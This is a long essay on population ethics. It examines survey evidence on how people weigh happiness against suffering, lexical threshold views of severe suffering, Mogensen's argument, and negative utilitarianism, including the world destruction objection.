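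A rating scale with equal numbers of steps on each side may encourage balanced answers, but it cannot be the whole explanation. A pilot with 101 people also used such a scale, from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good), and asked about pushing a button on a magical machine that creates an adult. Participants rated creating a happy person 4.4, barely better than neutral, and creating an unhappy one 1.4. Taken alone, the pilot suggests that most people consider making happy people neutral, while the published experiments suggest that hardly anybody does.

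The published results also seem to conflict, since people weighed suffering more heavily when they judged a whole population but not when they judged an extra person. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, one of two public reviews of the paper commissioned by The Unjournal, suggests reversing the question and asking what percentage of people would have to be unhappy for the world to be overall negative. If the average answer were also 75 per cent, people would be treating happiness and suffering alike, but would want a clear majority before calling a world either good or bad. They would call a world that was 60 per cent happy neither good nor bad.

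This would reconcile the two sets of results without giving suffering extra weight. The researchers explained "overall positive" as better to exist than not, which makes a wide neutral zone less likely, but participants may still have wanted a margin before approving of a world with torture. The test would be easy to run, but Reinstein, who summarised the evaluations, searched for follow-up studies and found none.

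### Whether participants could do the sums

The other evaluator, an anonymous economist, doubts that the answers express moral views at all. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), the economist argues that the studies are less valid because the utilitarian framework ignores much of what makes lives go well. The economist also objects that nobody has experience choosing between populations, and that a person at +100 would probably not stay there, because people adapt.

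The strongest evidence for these doubts comes from an experiment in which participants compared 4,000 people at +60 with 6,000 people at +40, two populations with the same total of 240,000. Only 47 per cent of participants recognised that the totals were equal, and only 35 per cent gave the correct total when asked. Among those who compared unhappy populations, at −60 and −40, only 26 per cent gave the correct total. More than a third gave the level of one person instead. In a later experiment, the researchers excluded 159 of 622 recruits who could not say how someone at level 0 would feel, although the instructions had told them. Ninety-six of them thought that such a person would be extremely unhappy.

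These mistakes do not explain every result. Participants preferred 4,000 happier people to 6,000 less happy ones, and the pattern held among those who had done all the sums correctly. Participants who compared unhappy populations preferred 6,000 people at −40 to 4,000 at −60 about as strongly. If badness grows faster with intensity than goodness does, as Mathison thinks, people should care more about intensity when the populations are unhappy, but participants gave it similar weight in both cases. However, they may have been comparing averages, without any view about how value grows with intensity.

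Participants treated happiness and suffering differently when only the size of the population varied. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. They always preferred fewer unhappy people, and more strongly as the numbers grew. This could mean that people care less about additional happiness as a population grows, but just as much about additional suffering. But several participants wrote that they worried about overcrowding, which the researchers had told them to ignore. That worry would count against large happy populations and even more against large unhappy ones.

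### Spears's couple

The economist Dean Spears had already tested a narrower claim, which philosophers call the Asymmetry. It holds that if a child would have a bad life, that is a reason not to create the child, but if a child would have a good life, that is no reason to create one. This is weaker than Benatar's view that coming into existence is always a harm. Jeff McMahan, the philosopher who named the Asymmetry, wrote that it agrees with common sense.

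Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, told participants about a couple with two children who could not decide whether to have a third. Participants read seven facts in random order and said whether each counted morally for having the child, against it, or neither. One fact was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and another was that the child would have an especially bad one. The other five, such as a talent for sport or a large inheritance, were there to make the question seem less strange.

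About 74 per cent of the 232 participants counted the happy life in favour and the unhappy life against. Only 12.5 per cent gave answers that fit the Asymmetry. A second group of 186 people, who answered on a nine-point scale, gave almost the same results. These results do not show that participants gave the two facts equal weight, and some of Spears's results suggest that a good life counted for less than a bad one.

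Spears also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, three sums that each have a tempting wrong answer. People who did better on it were more likely to count a good life as a reason to have a child. In a later experiment, he had half the participants take the test before the moral question, to make them think more slowly. About 56 per cent of them counted the best possible quality of life as a reason to have the child, compared with 38 per cent of the others. Spears draws on the psychologist Joshua Greene, who thinks quick emotional judgments deserve less trust on unfamiliar moral problems. But an arithmetic test may pick out people who like adding things up, or prompt others to do so, and neither would show that adding is the right way to think about possible children.

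Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that the experiment cannot show what people think of the Asymmetry. Participants might favour having a happy child because it would also delight its parents and siblings. In one later experiment, Spears told participants that everyone else would be equally well off either way, which made no difference to the results, but Aaron replies that the parents might still believe otherwise. His better objection is that the couple is undecided, perhaps because they fear that the child will be ill. Learning that the child will be happy removes that worry, so it is relevant to their decision even if it is not a reason to create someone. Participants could only choose "for", "against" or "irrelevant", so they would probably choose "for". Aaron also points out that no more than about 47 per cent of all participants in each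 later experiment counted even the best life in favour.

In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears adds that the Asymmetry conflicts with combinations of other principles that most people find hard to give up. This argues against the Asymmetry but does not defend the survey. His evidence that the other principles are intuitive is his informal experience with experts. The survey does count against McMahan's confident appeal to common sense. But to show that most people reject the Asymmetry, someone would have to repeat the survey with a scenario about a couple who had no worries for the news to remove.

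### What a trade ratio does to a total

Suppose a village has ten people, seven with a welfare of +4 and three with a welfare of −6. If happiness and suffering count equally, the total is 28 − 18 = 10. If suffering counts 1.5 times as much as happiness, the total is 28 − 27 = 1. If it counts three times as much, the total is 28 − 54 = −26, and someone might conclude that it would be better if the village did not exist, even though the lives in it are the same in each case.

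The ratio can also change what the village should do. Suppose the council can either raise each of the seven happy people by one unit or raise each of the three unhappy people by two. If happiness and suffering count equally, the first plan does more good, by 7 to 6. If suffering counts 1.5 times as much, the second does more, by 9 to 7.

Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, did the same calculation for the world, using Gallup polls from more than 150 countries between 2005 and 2011, published in the World Happiness Report. Respondents placed their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. The average was 5.3.

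Contestabile treats step 5 as neutral, lower steps as suffering and higher steps as happiness. For example, 9.5 per cent of people were on step 3, two steps below neutral, so they contribute 19 units of suffering. Worldwide, this gives 64 units of suffering and 97 of happiness. He then applies the ratios from Caviola and colleagues, multiplying suffering by 1.5 on step 4 and by steadily more on each lower step, up to 3 on step 0. This raises suffering to 138 units, or 58.6 per cent of the combined total.

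The result depends most on where the neutral point is. The table uses the same poll to show how much weight suffering would need, if every step of it had the same weight, for the total to turn negative.

| Neutral step | Units of suffering | Units of happiness | Weight at which the total turns negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 81 | 84 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 64 | 97 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 33 | 166 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 339 | 57 |

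In a pilot study by the Happier Lives Institute, 128 people put the point where they would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3 on average, which would make Contestabile's conclusion almost unavoidable. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks life becomes worth living at about step 1 or 2, and using that as the neutral point would make the conclusion untenable. If the neutral point is 5, the total turns negative when suffering is weighted against happiness at almost exactly the ratio people gave when they knew the feelings were equally intense.

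Contestabile replies to MacAskill that people may prefer a life of moderate suffering to no life at all, so a life can be worth living and still contain more suffering than happiness. The distinction is reasonable but fits awkwardly with Contestabile's weights, because Caviola and colleagues asked participants when it would be better for a world to exist than not, which is MacAskill's question.

Multiplying people's distance from neutral on the ladder by the trade ratios also risks counting the extra weight of suffering twice. Contestabile thinks the ratios mainly reflect how people experience suffering, because participants gave the same ratios for a single life as for a population. But if suffering weighs more heavily in people's own experience, they have presumably taken that into account in choosing a step on the ladder. A man whose back pain spoils his week, for example, will already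 have put himself on step 4 instead of step 6. Multiplying his distance from neutral makes sense only if suffering has moral weight beyond its effect on his life.

The ladder also records how people judge their lives, which may differ from how much they suffer. But polls tend to miss people who are homeless, displaced or very ill, as Contestabile observes, so the real distribution is probably worse than the published one. He doesn't rely on this for his conclusion, since nobody knows how much worse it is.

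### Surveys as evidence about value

Philosophers who argue about pain and pleasure often say that a judgment is obvious, and a survey can check whether other people find it so. Over a third of people think equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out, so neither side can claim that any sensible person would agree with it. People's judgments also depend on how the question is worded, and wording may also influence a philosopher who imagines pushing a button.

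It is hard to infer moral truths from people's beliefs. In the last of nine experiments by Caviola and colleagues, participants compared 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100 with a population containing the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −90. They tended to prefer the larger population, apparently because its average was better, although the only difference was 1,000 more people in terrible suffering. When asked in general terms about adding unhappy people who were less unhappy than average, participants said that it was bad. Their answers about concrete populations were therefore not a reliable guide to their own principles, and the researchers advise caution about drawing moral conclusions from them.

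Larger samples would reduce random error but not a bias that everyone shares, such as an evolved tendency to overestimate how bad pain is. Surveys of people who have experienced both severe pain and great joy would be more informative.

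## Whether happiness can make up for severe suffering

Anyone who asks how much happiness would make up for some suffering assumes that some amount would be enough. Nearly everyone in Rozin and Royzman's pilot rejected this when the pleasure was spread across many people.

Philosophers hold three main views on whether happiness can make up for severe suffering. On the fixed-rate view, making up for a unit of suffering takes the same amount of happiness whether the suffering comes from a headache or from torture. On the rising-rate view, severe suffering takes more happiness per unit than mild suffering, as it would if badness grew faster than intensity. On the lexical view, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering above some threshold of severity. The table uses invented numbers to show how many hours of mild happiness, at intensity 1, would make up for an hour of pain. The fixed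 rate is 1.5 units of happiness per unit of suffering, the rising rate treats badness as intensity to the power 1.5, and the lexical threshold is an intensity of 50.

| Intensity of the pain | Fixed rate | Rising rate | Lexical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 hours | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| 10 | 15 hours | 32 hours | 15 hours |
| 100 | 150 hours | 1,000 hours | No number is enough |

If preventing torture has lexical priority over adding happiness, we compare two outcomes first by how much torture they contain, and consider happiness only if those amounts are equal. The term "lexical" comes from the order of words in a dictionary, where every word beginning with *a* comes before every word beginning with *b*, whatever the later letters are.

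A rate that rises steeply enough can be hard to tell apart from a threshold. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a view on which no physically possible amount of milder suffering would be worse than one instance of the most extreme kind. Someone who holds this view will make the same choices as someone who believes in lexical priority, but can accept that some amount of mild suffering, too large to be physically possible, would be worse.

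Knutsson separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort, and the second is that no good thing can make up for torture. A person could accept the first and still think that years of joy could make up for torture. Accepting only the second is more awkward, because if enough mild headaches are worse than torture, it seems to follow that no joy can make up for those headaches either.

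### Within one life and between people

Mayerfeld, whom Mathison quotes, holds that "the bliss of millions cannot justify the lifelong torture of one". This trade might be unacceptable because the suffering is extremely severe, because the victim gets none of the bliss, or both.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Compensation Question* includes a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A technician is trapped in agony in a transmitter room during a World Cup match. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast and spoil the excitement of millions of viewers, though none of them would suffer. Most people would free him at once without asking how many were watching.

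On the fixed-rate view, the number of viewers must eventually matter. In a reply to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, the Center for Reducing Suffering offers a starker example with two possible outcomes. In the first, everyone lives for a century feeling exactly neutral and then has one very slight pain. In the second, one person is tortured for the century, while everyone else has fifty years of slight pains, fifty years of equally slight pleasures, and then two more slight pleasures. The fifty-year periods cancel out, so everyone else is three slight units better off in the second outcome, having avoided one pain and gained two pleasures. If the torture is as bad as three trillion of those units, the second outcome is better as long as more than a trillion people benefit. The rising-rate view would require more people, but some number would still be enough.

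Someone who rejects this result might think that nothing can make up for a century of torture, or only that it is unfair for one person to suffer for everyone else's pleasures. We can separate these reasons by putting the suffering and the happiness into a single life, as Tomasik does on his website, Reducing Suffering. He imagines a button that creates one person in torture and two in equally intense bliss, and finds it obvious that nobody should press it. He suspects that more people would press it if it created one person who alternated between an hour of torture and two hours of bliss. Contestabile (2016), in *A Review of Toby Ord's Essay*, finds it implausible to deny that happiness can compensate for suffering within one life, but reasonable to question whether one person's happiness can compensate for another's suffering.

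Tomasik would not press either button. During the hour of torture, he says, the person wishes not to exist, and later bliss does nothing for her at that moment. But a child being vaccinated gets nothing from her future health at that moment either, and hardly anyone thinks the vaccination is unjustified. Tomasik answers that people can consent to small pains for later benefits, whereas someone in agony would give up anything to make it stop.

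Other cases are more complicated because people use the victim as a means. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on one child living in filth and misery in a cellar, and some citizens leave the city after they learn about her. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, thinks readers sympathise with those citizens because it is wrong to treat a child that way. This is different from judging that the city's happiness cannot outweigh her misery, and leaving does not help her. When he imagines instead that she lives in a distant country, and that rescuing her would end the city's happiness only as a side effect, he no longer feels that the rescue must come first. Mayerfeld says that his own reaction to a similar case stays the same after this kind of change.

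The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* replies that the child's misery, though horrific, is far from the worst possible, so someone could set the threshold above it. It also objects that Mogensen's version involves destroying a city that already exists, which might be bad for other reasons. A fairer test would be whether creating the city and the child together is better than creating nobody.

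### Choices people make for themselves

The strongest case for trade-offs comes from people who accept severe pain and do not regret it. Many women who remember a terrible labour choose to have another child. Toby Ord, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks we should judge how bad things are for people by their scales, not ours. Someone who dislikes mushrooms has no reason to think they are bad for people who enjoy them. Similarly, an onlooker horrified by a woman's labour should defer to her when she says it was worth it.

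But these choices do not always trade pain for happiness. A mother may mean that her daughter was worth the pain, whether or not raising her made the mother happier. A climber with frostbite may value having reached the summit more than any pleasure he felt there. To show that happiness alone can make up for agony, we would need people who accepted agony only for the enjoyment that would follow, and were still glad they had.

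Tomasik replies that a person in extreme pain may judge the trade differently. Someone might agree beforehand to be burned in return for a large enough reward, regret the trade while burning, and approve of it again after forgetting how bad it was. A person judging calmly cannot fully imagine or remember the pain, as Harriet Martineau found a few hours after an attack, while a person in agony can think of almost nothing else.

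Tomasik concedes that a person in overwhelming bliss might accept an eternity of suffering to prolong it for a little while. He concludes that no one can judge such trades impartially, and he chooses to side with those in agony. So the judgment of someone in agony cannot by itself establish the lexical view. We also need a reason to trust it more than the judgment of someone in bliss, and siding with the sufferer assumes that suffering matters more.

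He takes the idea of unendurable pain partly from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the torturer O'Brien tells Winston that everyone has something they cannot endure. When Winston faces his worst fear, he begs O'Brien to do it to Julia, the woman he loves, instead. His plea is good evidence of how terrible the threat is, but it doesn't show that his suffering matters more than hers. So what people would give up under torture is a poor guide to what is worth giving up to prevent torture.

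Consent may still help define where a threshold lies. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, suggests that suffering is unbearable when it is so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it, and that one instance of unbearable suffering is worse than any amount of bearable suffering. On this account, the threshold is not a fixed intensity, since a constant pain might be bearable for an hour but unbearable after a day.

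Tomasik, who has proposed a similar test, points out several problems with it. A person who gets nothing in return for a pinprick has no selfish reason to consent to it, so the test could count a pinprick as unbearable. He suggests asking whether the person would accept the pinprick if they were going to experience all the world's future pleasures and pains themselves. But someone who did not care about paradise might still refuse, and many animals cannot weigh a future reward against a present pain.

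People also accept small risks of agony for ordinary pleasures. Suppose that one leisure trip in a million ends with the driver burning to death. If no amount of pleasure can make up for any chance of this, nobody should drive for pleasure. Someone who believes in a threshold might ignore risks this small. But if a million people each make such a trip, the chance that at least one of them burns to death is about 63 per cent. Each trip would be acceptable on its own, even though the trips together would probably lead to a death that no amount of pleasure could make up for. According to Mogensen, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that lexical theories cannot deal with risk without absurd results, though other philosophers have tried to show that they can.

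### From torture to a mild ache

The most common objection to lexical views uses a chain of small steps. Suppose making a pain ten per cent milder but twice as long always makes it worse. We can then start with a day of torture at intensity 100 and make this change repeatedly.

| Step | Intensity | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 day |
| 1 | 90 | 2 days |
| 2 | 81 | 4 days |
| 3 | 73 | 8 days |
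| 20 | 12 | about 2,900 years |
| 44 | just under 1 | about 48 billion years |

Two days of slightly milder torture seem worse than one day of the original torture. If every further step to milder pain over more days also makes things worse, then enough days of a mild ache are worse than one day of the original torture. The days can be spread across different people, since nobody lives long enough to have them all.

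The argument that enough mild pain is worse than torture has two premises. One is that, for any amount of any pain, a large enough amount of a slightly milder pain is worse. The other is that "worse than" is transitive, so if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. People who think badness grows with intensity at a fixed or rising rate can accept both premises and the conclusion. At a fixed rate, 100 days of an ache at intensity 1 are as bad as a day of torture at 100. If badness is intensity to the power 1.5, matching the torture takes 1,000 days. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, defends the most extreme version of the conclusion, that specks of dust in enough people's eyes are worse than one person's torture.

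Some versions of the chain are more persuasive than they should be. One that Vinding discusses starts with burning at 500 degrees Celsius for a day, moves to 490 degrees for ten days, and continues down to 50 degrees for 10<sup>45</sup> days. We may agree that the last of these is worse than the first only because someone exposed to 50 degrees for that long would eventually feel much more than uncomfortably hot. The chain has to compare feelings, so every day in the last row of the table must feel like only a mild ache.

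Critics of lexical views add that people cannot grasp 48 billion years of aches, and so cannot trust their impression that torture is worse. Vinding (2022) answers in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* that people may also neglect intensity. Few of us can grasp how bad a day of torture is, so our limited imagination might distort the comparison in both directions.

Most defenders of lexical views keep transitivity and deny that enough of a slightly milder pain is always worse than a more intense one. The simplest way to deny this is to name a level of intensity at which it fails. Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, gives the example of Justin Klocksiem, who thinks there is a sharp line between discomfort and genuine pain, so that no amount of discomfort just below the line is as bad as the mildest pain above it. Ord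 calls this kind of break "a very strange discontinuity", because two feelings that are almost the same would differ enormously in importance.

Vinding points out that nearly everyone already accepts one sharp line, since they agree that no number of exactly neutral hours is as bad as one very slightly unpleasant hour. He suggests that genuine pain might similarly add a new dimension of badness, perhaps because it involves a different brain circuit, and that this dimension could also begin gradually. But Klocksiem has to say that the faintest genuine pain is worse than a billion years of discomfort just short of it. The comparison with neutral hours does not make that easier to believe, because hours of discomfort contain badness that can add up and neutral hours contain none.

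### Lexical views without a sharp break

A lexical view does not need a sharp line between neighbouring pains. Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, explains this with a result by the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. One pain is strongly inferior to another if any amount of it, however small, is worse than any amount of the other. It is weakly inferior if this is true only of large enough amounts of it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved that the last pain in a sequence can be strongly inferior to the first even if no pain is strongly inferior to the one before it.

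Suppose there are five pains, and each further day of the same pain adds half as much badness as the day before. The total badness of each pain then approaches twice that of its first day.

| Pain | Badness of the first day | Limit for any number of days |
|---|---|---|
| A, the worst | 10 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 16 |
| C | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| D | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| E, the mildest | 4.1 | 8.2 |

One day of any of these pains is less bad than two days of the next milder one, so no pain is strongly inferior to its neighbour. Yet no number of days of E is as bad as one day of A, because the badness of E never reaches 10. If we build a chain by replacing each pain with enough days of the next milder one to be worse, one day of A has a badness of 10, two days of B have 12, and five days of C have 12.4. The chain stops there because no number of days of D can reach 12.4. The premise that enough of a slightly milder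 pain is always worse therefore holds for one day of C but fails for five.

Vinding also describes versions that do not depend on adding up days. For example, enough stubbed toes might be worse than any single method of torture, but not worse than three methods at once, because only the combination is unbearable.

If each extra day of pain adds less badness than the one before, then by the eleventh day pain E adds only about a thousandth of what it added on the first, although the person feels just as much pain. If we add up pains across different people in the same way, a headache becomes less important because other people have headaches too. Vinding replies that each extra headache can add the same amount of badness when we compare headaches with headaches, and less when we compare them with something more severe. The hundredth headache is then as bad as the first when compared with other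 headaches, but we would still have to discount it when deciding whether to cure a hundred headaches or one case of agony, which is the decision the objection was about.

Another option, which Vinding borrows from Knutsson, is to say that claims about one pain being worse than another can be true to a degree. It might be true to degree 0.01 that a severe pain is lexically worse than a slightly milder one, meaning that no amount of the milder pain is worse. If those degrees added up, the claim would be completely true of pains 100 steps apart. This avoids any sharp break, but it gives little help in the middle of the chain, where the claim is half true and a doctor still has to choose which patients to treat.

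### Mogensen's argument

In a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Mogensen shows that several plausible principles together imply that a life can contain so much suffering that no amount of well-being in other people's lives can make up for it. He does not claim that we should accept this conclusion, and is more interested in what we would have to give up to avoid it.

One of Mogensen's premises is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of "lousy" lives, his term for lives that are almost but not quite worth living. He adopts this premise because many people find the opposite view, the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, hard to believe. According to that conclusion, a vast number of lousy lives would be worse than ten billion long lives of unrelieved agony. It is the reverse of Parfit's original Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, there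 is a much larger population of lives barely worth living that would be better.

The other main premise, which he calls "always outweighable", is that however many excellent lives we add to a population, adding them makes things worse if enough lives not worth living come with them, even if those lives are only lousy.

The remaining premises are structural:

- **Completeness:** of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
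- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Separability:** the ranking of two populations does not depend on people who are the same in both.

The proof first reduces the number of tortured lives to one. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number of lousy ones, say a thousand. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be no worse than two thousand lousy ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion. But if ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy ones, they are worse than ten trillion. So a single tortured life is also worse than any number of lousy lives.

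Enough lousy lives can always outweigh blissful ones, so adding a trillion blissful lives along with enough lousy ones would make things worse. One tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives, so adding the trillion blissful lives along with one tortured life would also make things worse. The same reasoning works for any number of blissful lives.

The first half of the proof is also a problem for Vinding's gradual views. Given completeness, transitivity and separability, a weakly inferior life is also strongly inferior, so anyone who accepts weak inferiority without strong inferiority has to reject one of those three conditions. The ranking of the five pains above violates separability. If two days of D are worse than one day of C, then ten days of D should be worse than five days of C, but their total badness is only 10.2, compared with 12.4 for C.

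Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Without separability, whether a couple should have a child could depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt and how well off they were, which Parfit thought absurd. Mogensen finds it more plausible to give up completeness, but it still follows that there is some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, that happiness cannot make up for. He cites an estimate of 10<sup>28</sup> future people, so we should expect more than ten billion tortured lives unless each person's risk of living such a life is below one in a billion billion.

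Mogensen's argument fails if we accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and he thinks the argument may be a reason to accept it. He also considers rejecting both that conclusion and its opposite, by holding that enough lousy lives are neither better nor worse than the tortured ones. This implies that if the future will contain enough tortured lives, it would not be worse for all sentient life to end now, however many blissful lives the future would also contain. He considers this apparent support for extinction the greatest cost of the lexical view as well. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that the principle compares only very bad lives with good ones, so someone who accepts it can still regard killing as a comparable evil.

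The last option is to deny that excellent lives can always be outweighed. On lexical total utilitarianism, each life gets two scores, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for more trivial goods and bads. We add up each score across people, and compare the trivial totals only if the important ones are equal. An excellent life might score (1, 0) and a lousy one (0, −1). One excellent life and a trillion lousy ones come to (1, −1,000,000,000,000), which is still better than no lives at all. If a tortured life scores (−1, 0), two excellent lives make up for it.

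This could matter a great deal in practice. In 2007, American farms produced nearly nine billion meat chickens, which typically live for four to eight weeks. Mogensen thinks that if such lives are not worth living, they may fall only just short of it. Enough lives like these could outweigh the best human ones if excellent lives can always be outweighed, but otherwise no number could.

Denying this premise lets happiness make up for torture, but it puts a lexical threshold elsewhere, between excellent lives and those barely worth living. Lives can presumably vary in very small steps from one kind to the other. *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views* objects that, if so, a slight difference between two lives must somewhere make an enormous difference to their value. Ord's "strange discontinuity" then arises for happiness too.

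## Whether relieving suffering has moral priority

Someone who thinks enough happiness can make up for any suffering may still think that relieving suffering should come first. Suppose a dentist could raise one man's welfare by five units by ending his toothache, and a pianist could raise another man's by five units with a recital. The five units already include any extra weight that pain has in a sufferer's own life, so the two men would benefit equally. Anyone who thinks the toothache should come first therefore needs a moral reason beyond the size of the benefit.

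### Popper's appeal and Ross's duty

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper wrote that suffering "makes a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and that people have no comparable reason to make "a man who is doing well anyway" happier. Mathison complains that Popper did little to justify this view and seems to have found it obvious. According to Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Popper meant it as a principle for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. On this reading, Popper held that governments should aim for the least avoidable suffering, not the greatest happiness.

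In 1939, W. D. Ross wrote that people have some obligation to produce pleasure for others, and "still more to prevent or minimize pain". He held separately that the duty not to harm people is weightier than the duty to do them good. The clerk who destroyed the blind man's letter broke the duty not to harm, although he caused the blind man no suffering. Someone who ignores a neighbour's toothache has not harmed the neighbour, and so breaks only the duty to prevent pain.

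Many cases that seem to support a priority for relief involve causing harm, like the button that would cause one person agony and give others bliss. To test whether relief has priority, we need cases like the toothache and the recital, in which nobody causes the suffering.

Ross did not think either duty was absolute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he listed five basic duties, including keeping promises and not harming others, and held that any of them can give way to a weightier one. He allowed that a substantially greater pleasure for one person could justify inflicting pain on another. His claim is only about duties, so someone could agree that the dentist has the stronger duty and still think the world would be just as good if the pianist played instead.

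### Negative utilitarianism

Negative utilitarianism gives suffering priority in judging which outcomes are best. In its absolute form, only suffering counts, and people ought to minimize it. In its moderate form, which Ord calls weak, happiness counts too, but a unit of suffering counts for more than a unit of happiness. Views that give suffering, or the worst of it, lexical priority fall between these two forms.

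Popper is often called the founder of negative utilitarianism, but the philosopher R. N. Smart coined the term in 1958 to criticize him. Mathison thinks Popper never held the absolute form that Smart attacked. He groups Popper with H. B. Acton, who thought that suffering usually matters more than happiness, but that making a happy man happier could be more urgent than lessening suffering that someone else had brought on himself. Ord knows of no mainstream philosopher who has supported negative utilitarianism, but Mathison points out that Peter Singer held a version concerned with preferences in 1979 and later abandoned it.

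Smart's objection was that if only suffering counts, someone who could painlessly destroy all life ought to do it, since this would prevent all future suffering. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same objection in 1955, against his own view that some evils are too great for any good to make up for. Popper replied to Smart that he had meant his principle as a rule of thumb for governments, never as a test of whether an act is right.

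Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that most philosophers who use this objection favour theories with the same problem. Classical utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly and replace them with other beings if this raised the total of happiness minus suffering. The table gives an example with invented numbers. The moderate form in the last column gives suffering double weight.

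| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Classical total | Moderate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives | 100 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone dies and others replace them | 300 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

An absolute negative utilitarian would choose the outcome in which everyone dies, and a classical utilitarian would choose the one in which others replace them. If the only options were to let everyone live or to replace them, the absolute negative utilitarian would let them live, because replacing them would increase suffering from 20 to 150. Vinding adds that a classical utilitarian would have to approve of the replacement even if the killing were excruciating, provided the new beings were happy and numerous enough.

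The moderate form does best in this example, but only because the example contains little suffering. If the living had 60 units of suffering instead of 20, their moderate total would be 100 − 120 = −20, and the moderate form would imply that it would be better for everyone to die. Classical utilitarianism has the same implication whenever suffering exceeds happiness. It may be hard to tell when that is the case, especially for animals. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. They rated caged hens similarly, at −8 and −7, but one rated chickens raised for meat at 3 and the other at −8.

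Knutsson considers several advantages that classical utilitarians might claim over negative utilitarians, but he notes that two of these are open to both sides. Both can say that killing everyone would almost never be the best option in practice. For negative utilitarians, this is because wild animals might multiply after humans died out, or new creatures that suffer might evolve. Both can also say that good people should train themselves never to consider such an act. Knutsson finds this second reply unsatisfactory for both, because the act would still be right if it had the best results. He thinks negative utilitarians have a slight advantage, because killing to prevent suffering, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, seems less objectionable than killing to make room for happier beings.

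This is a good reply to classical utilitarians, and Knutsson expects that it would also work against similar theories. It does not help against Ross, who could say that both acts violate the duty not to harm. It also does not answer another objection to the absolute form, one that involves no killing. Ord imagines a utopia of love and joy, without any suffering, that is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving its people only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. If only suffering counted, someone who could prevent this would have no reason to do so.

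Knutsson answers that there is no positive well-being to lose. He says he has never noticed a feeling he would call better than neutral, and that even his major accomplishments brought him mainly relief, sometimes mixed with excitement about what to do next. If he is right about everyone, the utopia loses nothing that matters. But the absolute form then depends on Schopenhauer's view of happiness, and anyone who thinks the woman at the sink enjoyed her neighbour's piano has a good reason to reject that view.

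Someone who gives suffering priority need not be a utilitarian of any kind. Vinding quotes Mayerfeld, who thinks death is bad because people need to stay alive to complete their projects, and that respect for their autonomy rules out thwarting their wish to live. Someone with these views can oppose destroying the world even if its suffering outweighs its happiness. Whether suffering has priority is then only a question of how much it matters compared with happiness.

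### Constant and variable asymmetry

Woodard distinguishes two ways relieving ill-being could matter more than adding an equal amount of well-being. If the asymmetry is constant, removing a unit of ill-being always has the same moral importance, and always more than adding a unit of well-being. If it is variable, removing a unit of ill-being matters more the more ill-being the person has, and adding a unit of well-being matters less the more well-being they have. The table uses invented weights to compare these views with the view that the two matter equally.

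| One-unit improvement | Symmetry | Constant asymmetry | Variable asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-being falls from 10 to 9 | 1 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Ill-being falls from 1 to 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Well-being rises from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Well-being rises from 9 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

On the constant view, the importance of a benefit halves at the neutral point. Woodard compares this with sufficiency views, on which helping people matters most until they have enough. But few people think that someone with no suffering and no happiness has enough, so the neutral point is an odd place for the drop. The constant view also gives no more priority to ending agony than to ending boredom when both remove the same amount of ill-being.

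The variable view avoids both problems, and Mayerfeld accepts a version of it. But on this view the weights fall as a person becomes better off, and they fall no more between the last unit of ill-being (2.1) and the first unit of well-being (2.0) than between any other neighbouring units. Relieving mild suffering would therefore have hardly any priority over adding mild happiness, and most of the priority would go to severe suffering.

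### Better for someone and morally worse

Ord argues that any view of this kind sometimes favours making people worse off. Suppose a hungry man stays to watch the end of a film. Staying gives him 3 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, so he is better off by 1. But if suffering counts double morally, the outcome is worse by 1 (3 − 4 = −1), even though nobody else is affected.

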